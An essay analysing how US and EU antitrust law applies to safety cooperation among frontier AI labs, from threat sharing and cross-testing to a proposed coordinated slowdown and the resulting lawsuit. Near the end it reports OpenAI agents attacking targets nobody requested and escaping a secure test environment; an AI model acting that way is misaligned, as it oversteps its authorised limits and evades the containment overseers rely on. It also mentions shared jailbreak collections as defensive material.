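American law protects a lab's freedom to turn away a customer on its own, and EU law limits that freedom only for dominant firms. But two labs that agree to turn away the same customer may break the law even if neither is dominant. When competitors make an agreement, its content often matters more than their market share.

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver to do so (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). That month, a lawsuit accused the three companies and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A senior US official said enforcers would need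 to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Whether OpenAI is right about the waiver depends on what the labs are doing together. The table starts with the least risky form of cooperation.

| Form | Usual legal treatment | Danger sign | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Rarely a problem | Labs agree on what to hold back | Each lab decides alone what to publish |
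| Sharing threat and incident information | Courts look at effects | Reports reveal prices, customers or unreleased models | Technical details only, sent through an outside body |
| Testing each other's models | Courts look at effects | Product staff see a rival's unreleased model | Released models, or an independent tester |
| Joint standards | Lawful if open and voluntary | Competitors control a test that a rival must pass | Open membership, published criteria, freedom to exceed the standard |
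| A common acceptable-use policy | Doubtful if binding | Labs promise to ban the same lawful use | Model clauses that each lab may change or ignore |
| A shared list of banned customers | Doubtful | A ban by one lab triggers a ban by all | Facts about misuse, a right of correction, separate decisions |
| A joint refusal to supply | Sometimes condemned outright | The agreement itself | Separate decisions, or a government order |

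### What labs may tell each other

A lab that publishes a paper on its own makes no agreement with anyone, and any competitor can read it. The legal risk arises when labs coordinate what to withhold. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) assessed 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101. They concluded that voluntary guidance on responsible publication would usually be lawful, but that a binding agreement to withhold research could be a restriction by object. They suggest removing dangerous methods from papers or showing the full version only to approved readers.

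Private exchanges of information need more care, because a firm that knows what its rivals are about to do has less reason to compete hard. American courts judge most such exchanges under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers. The Supreme Court said the legality of an exchange depends largely on the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. Sharing current prices in a concentrated industry carries about the highest legal risk. The frontier labs already form a concentrated industry, so they have to be strict about what information they share.

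EU law is stricter. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting of mobile operators could be enough to infringe competition law, and that courts may presume that a firm uses what it has heard. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements list information that is particularly risky to exchange, including pricing intentions, production capacity and the features of future products. For an AI lab, that means token prices, computing capacity and the abilities of unreleased models. Hua and Belfield add that information is more sensitive if it is secret, recent and specific to one firm, and if the firms exchanging it cover much of the market.

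Most threat information is recent and secret but has little bearing on how labs compete. Neither a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, nor an attacker's network address reveals a lab's future prices. An old American precedent also supports sharing information about dishonest customers. In *Cement Manufacturers* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement suppliers to tell each other about certain contracts to protect themselves from fraud. Builders had been taking out fixed-price contracts with several suppliers for the same job, which got them cheap cement they were not entitled to. In 2014 the US agencies declared that antitrust should not obstruct legitimate sharing about cyber threats, and the law firm Pillsbury notes their view that such technical information is unlikely to raise concerns.

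The main channel for such exchanges between AI labs is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum spent a year defining the scope of the exchange with its members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In March 2025 the members signed the agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols.

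Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive of the three, because labs also sell some of them, including offensive hacking and the ability of models to act on their own. Suppose one lab warns another that a model due in March can break into well-defended networks. The second lab learns about a danger, but also about a competitor's product and its launch date. The first lab could have described the test and its result without giving the model's name or the date. If an outside body passed on the warning, it could also remove the lab's name.

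Hua and Belfield consider advance warning of a release, which they call a "heads-up", riskier than other exchanges because it concerns future products and the conversation gives the labs a chance to agree on a delay. They recommend sending the material to an independent body for review against criteria fixed in advance. But the body must not pass the secrets on. In *AC-Treuhand*, the General Court upheld a decision against a Swiss consultancy that had helped run a chemicals cartel, although it sold no chemicals itself.

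Aggregating data is the usual remedy for sensitive figures, but it works poorly with so few labs. If two labs report their spending on safety tests and an outside body publishes an average of $40 million, the lab that spent $30 million knows that the other spent $50 million. The US agencies had a safe harbour for surveys of health care prices and costs until 2023. It required at least five contributors, none with more than 25 per cent of the total, and data more than three months old. Lawyers still use it as a rough guide. The frontier labs would fail this test for figures weighted by sales, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both above 25 per cent in Menlo Ventures' survey. For commercially sensitive figures, it would be safer for the outside body to publish only whether every lab had met a stated minimum.

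The Forum's small membership creates a different risk. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. If membership becomes important for keeping a model secure, excluding a competitor without good reason could harm competition. Hua and Belfield say membership rules should be objective and apply equally to everyone. The Forum could reduce this risk fairly easily by passing urgent warnings to non-member developers.

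### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. In one of OpenAI's tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's models answered more often but also made more things up.

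The exercise covered only models that were already on sale. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this a potential shortfall, because tests before release could find a problem before it reached users. To a competition lawyer, though, this limit was the exercise's best feature, because apart from the relaxed safeguards, each company saw a product it could have bought, and the published results were as useful to deployers as to the two labs.

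Testing an unreleased model would be harder to defend, since the tester would learn roughly what its competitor was about to sell. The labs would need to restrict who could see the results and what those people could do with them. Courts may accept such restrictions as ancillary restraints, meaning restrictions reasonably necessary to a wider legitimate venture. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), two agencies that supplied travelling nurses worked together to fill vacancies, and one promised not to recruit the other's employees. The Ninth Circuit found the promise reasonably necessary to the collaboration, so it applied the rule of reason instead of condemning the promise outright.

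The European test is stricter. As Hua and Belfield explain, the restriction must be directly related to the main agreement, proportionate to it, and so necessary that the venture would be impossible without it, not just more difficult. A promise to keep test results away from product teams should qualify, as should a promise not to train on the outputs. A tester's promise not to launch a competing model until the tests were over would fail in Europe and probably in America, because a lab can test a competitor's model while selling its own.

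Hua and Belfield also considered labs lending staff to competitors. This could be lawful as part of a joint research project, but they doubted that anyone could fully prevent leaks when a visiting engineer talks to a competitor's employees every day. They preferred an outside auditor, though they allowed for competitors to monitor each other if nobody else had the skills. At the time, few outsiders could have tested a frontier model properly. Evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute now test these models, so that exception is harder to use.

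Larger joint projects may not get automatic protection either. The EU's 2023 exemption for joint research covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25 per cent or less when they make the agreement. If European market shares resemble Menlo's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together are well above that in model access for businesses. A project above the ceiling can still be lawful, but the labs would have to assess its effects on competition themselves.

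### Safety standards that shut out rivals

Standards can help competition by letting customers compare products, and a common test for dangerous abilities would do that. American courts therefore normally apply the rule of reason to standard-setting. But the firms that know enough to write a standard usually also sell the products it covers, and some have used that position against competitors. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, warned of a "long history" of anticompetitive standards that industries had justified on safety grounds. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could still handle AI safety effectively within existing law.

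*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned a small maker of gas heaters. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and rival heater makers, tested heaters and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners' heater failed the tests twice, and gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for it. Radiant Burners alleged that its heater was safer than approved ones, that the tests were not objective and that competitors influenced them. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court held that the allegations, if true, described a per se violation.

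The refusal to supply gas made the allegations much more serious. If the association had only published a poor test result, customers could have ignored it and bought the heater anyway. AI labs could create a similar problem if they wrote a safety test and cloud companies agreed to carry only models that passed it. A developer with a safe but unusual model might then be unable to reach many of its customers.

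In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe manipulated a vote on an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association published the code, and many American governments adopted it as law. At the association's annual meeting in 1980, members voted on a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The manufacturers argued that plastic pipes could be dangerous in a fire. The association's board found that they had circumvented its rules without breaking them.

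A jury awarded Indian Head, a maker of plastic pipes, $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict, rejecting the steel makers' argument that they were trying to influence legislation. Firms with a commercial interest may help set a standard, but the procedures must prevent them from biasing the result. An AI standards body would therefore be unwise to give each member one vote if the largest labs could pay to enroll more members.

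A standards body can also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a manufacturer of boiler safety devices sat on the committee that interpreted the society's code. He helped draft an enquiry to the committee, and the reply suggested that a competitor's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

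In the EU, a standard normally falls outside Article 101 if every competitor can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to the standard is on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Hua and Belfield took these conditions from the Commission's 2011 guidelines, and the 2023 version keeps them. They applied the conditions to the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and non-profits, and found its standards suitably voluntary and public but its decision-making hard to follow.

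The 2023 guidelines also added more lenient rules for sustainability standards. They define sustainability broadly, including human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a standard for preventing cyberattacks might qualify, though nobody has tested this. If the firms involved together have more than 20 per cent of a market, the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. A filter that refused many harmless requests might fail that condition, even if it also stopped attacks.

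### Two warnings from the car industry

After scientists linked Los Angeles smog to car exhausts in the early 1950s, the main American carmakers set up a joint research programme through their trade association. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. Local officials wanted the industry to solve the problem, and sharing patents could have brought a solution sooner.

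In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association and its four largest members, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had used the programme to avoid competing over pollution controls, and had agreed that none would fit new devices before the others. According to the complaint, in 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the carmakers fitted exhaust controls for the 1966 model year.

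The companies settled that autumn without admitting the allegations. The court's decree barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the technology, and it required them to license their patents to others. The patent-sharing agreement had contributed to the problem because it reduced the advantage any one company could gain by inventing a better device. Labs that promise to share every safety technique may likewise weaken their own reasons to develop new ones.

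The European case also began with engineers, from Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, who met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. In 2021 the European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 the companies had also agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Using more AdBlue would have cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly. All three companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but the agreement removed the uncertainty about whether a competitor would do so.

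The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated an agreement that restricted only technical development as a cartel, and it reduced the fines for that reason. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation had raised no concern, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, quality standards for AdBlue and joint work on dosing software.

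A common file format for AI labs' incident reports resembles the carmakers' standard filler neck, which was lawful. A common minimum for safety testing can also be lawful, as long as each lab is free to test more and to advertise that it does. But if the labs agree that two weeks of testing is enough and that none of them will test for longer, their agreement closely resembles the carmakers' unlawful agreement on tank size and would be hard to defend as a safety measure.

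### A common acceptable-use policy

Deployers currently benefit from differences between providers' policies. OpenAI forbids political campaigning and Anthropic does not, so an honest campaign-software firm can build on Claude. If the two companies jointly adopted OpenAI's rule, the firm could use neither company's models. A joint ban on malware would harm competition much less because it would exclude no lawful business.

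American courts have long distrusted agreements between competitors to impose the same terms on customers. In *Paramount Famous Lasky v. United States* (1930), ten film distributors with about 60 per cent of the business had agreed to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract that required arbitration. The Supreme Court accepted that arbitration might suit the industry but held the arrangement illegal because it suppressed competition over terms. An agreement on a product's contents can be just as risky. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against pasta makers who had agreed to use a cheaper blend of wheat during a shortage of durum, partly because the agreement held down durum's price.

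In the EU, standard contract terms are usually lawful if any competitor can help draft them and their use is open to everyone and voluntary. In its guidelines, the Commission is more cautious about terms that determine what the customer gets. An acceptable-use policy partly does this, because a ban on using a model for campaigning, for example, changes the product the deployer receives.

The labs could ask an outside body to publish model clauses, with definitions of terms such as "malware" and alternative wordings for disputed uses. Each lab would then decide which clauses to adopt. Deployers could compare the policies more easily, and a lab that wanted to attract customers with a more permissive rule could still do so. The labs should not tell each other which clauses they plan to adopt.

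### Banned customers and joint refusals

A shared list of banned customers can prevent someone whom one lab has caught writing malware from opening an account with another the next day. It also spreads mistakes. Suppose 10,000 honest customers use three labs, and each lab independently bans 1 per cent of them by mistake. The expected number banned by all three is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

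or practically nobody. If each lab bans everyone on the others' lists, a customer loses all three suppliers whenever any one of them makes a mistake. The number is then

10,000 × (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 297

and some of those customers may be businesses that compete with the labs.

Courts have been fairly tolerant of shared customer lists that leave each supplier to decide whom to serve. The cement makers in the 1925 case also told each other which customers were late in paying, and the Supreme Court found no agreement to refuse them credit. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU Court of Justice allowed Spanish lenders, in principle, to share information about borrowers through a register, as long as the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which lender had supplied the information, and all lenders could use it on equal terms. The frontier labs' market might be too concentrated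 to meet the first condition, so the design of their list would matter more.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines also generally allow firms to keep a joint database of suppliers that use unsustainable methods, if the firms do not require each other to stop buying from those suppliers. By analogy, a safety database shared by labs should record what a customer did, such as "used stolen identity documents to open 40 accounts", and leave out labels such as "banned". Each lab would check the evidence and decide for itself whether to serve the customer. The customer should be able to see and correct the entry, unless that would help an attacker.

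If the labs agree in advance to act on the list, their agreement becomes a joint refusal to supply, or boycott. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), American courts have condemned only some boycotts outright. About 100 office-supply shops owned a buying cooperative, which expelled its member Pacific Stationery without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but no longer received a share of its profits. The Supreme Court refused to condemn the expulsion outright, under the per se rule, unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something shops needed to compete.

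The Court said that the boycotts it had condemned outright in earlier cases were generally attempts to disadvantage a competitor, often by cutting off supplies or customers that the competitor needed. Many of the boycotting firms were dominant, and they had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take about 95 per cent of businesses' spending on direct model access in Menlo's survey. If they agreed to stop supplying an independent coding tool that competed with their own products, they would fit the Court's description closely. An agreement to cut off a gang of fraudsters would not fit it, because the gang does not compete with the three companies, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason.

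In *SCK and FNK v Commission* (1997), the EU's General Court held that a boycott restricted competition, though its organisers defended it as a safety measure. Dutch crane-hire companies had set up a body to certify that members met safety and quality standards, and its rules forbade members to hire cranes from uncertified firms. The ban might have been acceptable if the scheme had been open, independent and transparent and had recognised equivalent guarantees from elsewhere. The scheme did not meet these conditions, partly because it refused to accept other forms of proof. The same objection would apply to a rule that labs could supply only security firms approved by a group of labs.

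### Europe's public-interest exception

The EU Court of Justice has sometimes allowed an association's rules to restrict competition for the sake of another public interest. *Wouters* (2002) concerned a Dutch bar rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the rule limited competition but held that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and confidentiality. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to the anti-doping rules under which two swimmers had been suspended. A rule of this kind falls outside Article 101 if it pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary.

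This exception looked promising for AI safety because, unlike Article 101(3), it does not require labs to show that safety benefits consumers economically, which Hua and Belfield expected to be difficult. American law has had no such exception for harmful agreements since *Professional Engineers*.

In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court narrowed the *Wouters* exception considerably. Twelve leading football clubs had announced a new competition in 2021, and FIFA and UEFA, the sport's governing bodies, had threatened to punish clubs and players that joined. Their rules required new competitions to get their approval but set no transparent and objective criteria for granting it. The Court held that such rules restricted competition by object, and that the *Wouters* exception does not cover restrictions by object. FIFA and UEFA could therefore defend the rules only under Article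 101(3), which required them to prove actual benefits.

The exception may still help labs if they adopt a vetting standard with clear criteria and it happens to make access more expensive for small firms. But the earlier cases involved bodies that regulated a profession or a sport, and a court might treat an association of AI companies differently. The exception no longer covers a joint boycott of competitors or an agreement not to improve safety. British courts do not have to follow *Superleague* and could keep the wider version.

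### Joint action against distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors that distilled their models in breach of their terms of service. The cooperation has a security purpose, but the terms also protect the three companies from competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an official estimate that distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in revenue each year.

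The labs' cooperation stops short of jointly enforcing their bans. A Just Security article cites June testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. By his account, they compared evidence and then acted separately. The article, written by people who had developed a legislative proposal on the subject, favors letting the labs do more.

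*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) is the precedent that should worry the labs most. Dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that also sold copies of their designs, which copyright did not protect. The Guild inspected shops, kept a list of those that did not cooperate and held hearings for accused retailers. It argued that copying was unfair and damaged the industry. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal and said that even if copying were unlawful under state law, the designers could not jointly punish it. AI labs are in a similar position, since they probably own no copyright in their models' outputs.

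*Cement Manufacturers* helps the labs more if they focus on deception. According to Just Security, the Chinese labs used deception to get access to the American models. The think tank CNAS has identified information that would help detect this, such as account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a text into a code, so two labs can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. The labs can share all of this without discussing prices or agreeing on whom to supply.

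The labs should not share information about customers whose only breach is to train a competing model. A start-up that uses its real name, pays its bills and trains a small coding model on Claude's answers may be breaking Anthropic's terms, but it has not deceived anyone. If Anthropic passed its name to OpenAI and Google, and they closed its accounts too, the three companies would find it difficult to defend their conduct under competition law. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, recommended countering distillation with broader measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies to monitor misuse. This approach also makes sense under antitrust law, because sharing information that helps to catch hackers and fraudsters is easier to justify than sharing a list of customers who train models.

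Successful joint action against distillation would affect competition. Meserole told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. Chinese open models are one of the main alternatives for a deployer that dislikes an American provider's terms. If joint action restored a lead of a year or more, defenders would have more time to prepare for dangerous abilities, but deployers would find it harder to switch away from American providers. An American court could count that loss of choice as harm to competition if the labs caused it by agreeing to exclude customers. The case against the labs would be much weaker if each had become better at detecting false identities on its own.

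## Agreements to slow or pause development

Labs that share threat reports or test each other's models can still decide what to release and when. An agreement to pause training, delay releases or limit how fast models improve takes away some of that freedom. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

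A small example shows why labs want to slow down together or not at all. Two labs score each outcome by combining their profits with their own fear of an accident. If both race, each scores 6, and if both slow down, each scores 8. If only one slows down, it scores 3 and its rival scores 9. Each lab therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 6. In 2023 an open letter asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused because, according to Felstead, none could be confident the others would follow.

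Two shopkeepers deciding whether to cut prices would face the same payoffs. Each would prefer an agreement not to cut them, but competition law forbids it because customers would pay more. An agreement between labs to slow or pause development differs in that it might also protect the public, but American law gives that difference very little weight.

### Limits on output in American law

Competitors can raise prices by agreeing on a price or by agreeing to supply less. American courts treat both kinds of agreement alike. The usual authority is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned the NCAA's limits on how many football games its members could sell to television. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

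In that case, however, the Court applied the rule of reason, because competing colleges must agree on rules and fixtures to produce a football season at all. The NCAA's plan openly restricted output, so the Court required the NCAA to justify it even without a detailed study of the market. The NCAA lost because it could not do so.

AI labs would struggle to use the football argument, since each can build a model without the others. They might do better to attach a short pause to a real joint project. If two labs found the same flaw in their models and paused work on those models for three weeks to repair it together, a court might accept the pause as an ancillary restraint. Calling the arrangement a joint venture would not be enough. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* reports that a federal appeals court told American Airlines, which was defending an alliance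 with another airline, that this label does not rule out the per se rule or a shortened review.

The labs could also point out that no court has ruled on an agreement about the pace of AI development, and that judges are supposed to reserve the per se rule for practices they know well. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), from doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. It refused to make an exception just because judges had little antitrust experience with health care.

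A more promising argument is that slower improvement does not limit output. The labs would still sell as many tokens as customers wanted, but the models would improve more slowly. There is little case law on this. The smog case against the American carmakers ended in a settlement, and the pasta makers' agreement also affected a price.

Improvement is much of what AI customers pay for. An agreement that caused a three-month halt in the fall in costs that Epoch AI measured would leave customers paying nearly twice as much for the same performance as they would under competition. Few price-fixing cartels raise prices that much. A judge who saw such figures might treat a limit on the quality of tokens the same as a limit on their number.

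Even under the rule of reason, the labs would struggle to defend such an agreement. Three labs receive nearly all the spending in Menlo's survey, so harm to competition would be fairly easy to prove, and *Professional Engineers* rules out the defense that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by a test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. That is possible, but the doctrine offers little support for such a ruling.

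### The European counterpart

EU law is clearer on whether slowing improvement restricts competition. Article 101 lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among its examples of prohibited agreements, and British law uses nearly the same words. A pact to slow model development would therefore probably be a restriction by object. Signing the pact in San Francisco would not exempt it, because EU law covers agreements that are carried out in the EU or have substantial effects there.

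A good motive does not prevent an agreement from being a restriction by object. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors with too much capacity agreed that some of them would leave the industry and that those who stayed would compensate them. They wanted to cut capacity by about a quarter, and a government-backed study had recommended cuts. The Court of Justice held that the agreement was a restriction by object even if the processors were also trying to rescue an industry in crisis. They had to make that argument under Article 101(3).

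The European Commission granted such an exemption to an agreement on output in 1999. The makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe had agreed to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and the Commission put the environmental benefit to society at more than seven times the extra cost. This is the best European precedent for the labs, but a pause would hold back their best products, while the washing-machine makers gave up their worst and remained free to develop better ones.

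The labs would also have to prove a benefit that nobody can measure well. In a hypothetical case, a six-month slowdown costs European customers €3 billion in delayed improvements and lowers the chance of a €400 billion cyber disaster from 3 per cent to 2, for an expected saving of €4 billion. If those customers would bear 80 per cent of the damage, their share of the saving is €3.2 billion, which is more than they lose, and the labs satisfy this condition. If the slowdown lowers the chance only to 2.5 per cent, their share is €1.6 billion and the labs fail, so the outcome depends on half a percentage point of risk.

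Article 101(3) also requires that competition remain in a substantial part of the market. Anthropic's research institute wrote in 2026 that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. The closer a pause comes to that description, the less competition it leaves. The labs could argue that they would still compete on price, speed and service with their existing models, which is reasonable for a pause of a few weeks but weak for one lasting a year.

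### Pausing after a failed test

The most developed design for a pause is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 proposal, which links pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers would test their frontier models. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate the capability and find ways to contain it, and work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

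The legal risk depends mainly on what obliges other developers to stop. In the loosest version, each lab decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust concern in that case, because section 1 requires an agreement, but also little benefit, because a lab that stops alone mostly changes which lab leads.

In another version, the labs sign an agreement to pause after a failed test. Felstead thinks a court might treat this as a naked output restriction, meaning one that serves no wider joint venture, and condemn it per se. The condition does not remove that risk, because the labs have still promised each other to withhold products.

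Alaga and Schuett also describe a version with a shared auditor. Each lab makes a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, so the labs need not sign anything with each other. Felstead finds this more defensible but points out that one firm's failure still suppresses another firm's output. The effect can be large. Take four labs, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in any quarter, independently of the others. If a lab pauses only for its own failures, it loses one quarter in ten. If every failure stops all four, the chance of a pause is

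1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

or about one quarter in three. Most of the time a lab spends paused would then result from other labs' failures.

American courts also treat separate contracts as an agreement among rivals when each firm signs on the understanding that the others will too. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer persuaded leading toy makers, one by one, to restrict their sales to discount warehouse clubs. The makers were reluctant to give up those sales alone and wanted assurance that their competitors would too. The appeals court upheld the finding that the makers had in effect agreed with each other. Labs that accepted a shared auditor only if their rivals did would be in much the same position.

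Felstead's most important point is that the features that make any binding pause credible also help a plaintiff prove an agreement and its terms. The labs must make commitments, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defection, and each of these provides evidence. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Lawyers in ordinary cartel cases may search through years of emails for equally good evidence. A vague pact would be harder to prove, but the labs would have little reason to trust it.

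Alaga and Schuett's remaining version legally requires testing and pausing. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest answer, because firms that obey a binding statute are not conspiring.

Without legislation, the labs could keep the common safety test but drop the duty to stop when another lab fails it. If one lab needs three weeks to make its model pass and another needs nine, an ordinary safety standard lets the faster lab launch six weeks earlier and profit from being better at safety, while a common pause makes it wait for the slower one. The carmakers' agreements on pollution controls also made faster firms wait for slower ones, and competition lawyers should worry about this part of a pause most.

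### From an essay to a lawsuit

Anthropic's institute had already said, in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, that it expected Anthropic to slow its work or stop for a time, provided that its closest competitors did the same and outsiders could check that they had. In July, senior staff from leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported over 1,100 signatures on what appears to be the same statement, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

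On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

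Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, promising outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, they would coordinate with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his suggested remedy, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

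Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that no careful lab should have to fall behind. This sentence will probably interest plaintiffs more than the remarks on antitrust, because a cartel offers its members the same assurance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public on the same day. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman added two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks.

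In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also objected to the comparison with banks, which have resident supervisors because the government requires them. His criticism has some force in competition law, because a general slowdown tends to preserve the leader's advantage. But a plaintiff does not need to show that Anthropic wanted to preserve its lead, because an output restriction can be illegal even if the companies behind it are sincere.

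### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. Deployers that buy API access do not obviously belong to that group, although a slowdown could harm them far more than it harms a chatbot subscriber.

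The plaintiffs allege that the four companies breached section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes paid subscriptions worth less. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs support each company's right to slow down by itself and do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

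The complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses, which is unusual for a conspiracy case. The plaintiffs say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

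*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) is the defendants' best case for arguing that parallel statements do not amount to an agreement. Telephone and internet customers alleged that the large regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted a chief executive's public statement that entering a neighbour's territory might bring in a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court held that the complaint should be dismissed because a plaintiff must plead facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour is not enough if each firm had its own reasons for it.

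Every lab had its own reasons to worry in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, and later that month Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment again. A company may well stop training in those circumstances without consulting anyone. Praising a rival's essay also doesn't commit a company to following it. Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could easily refer to safety tests rather than slower development. It is hard to identify a rate, date or model that the four companies are supposed to have agreed on.

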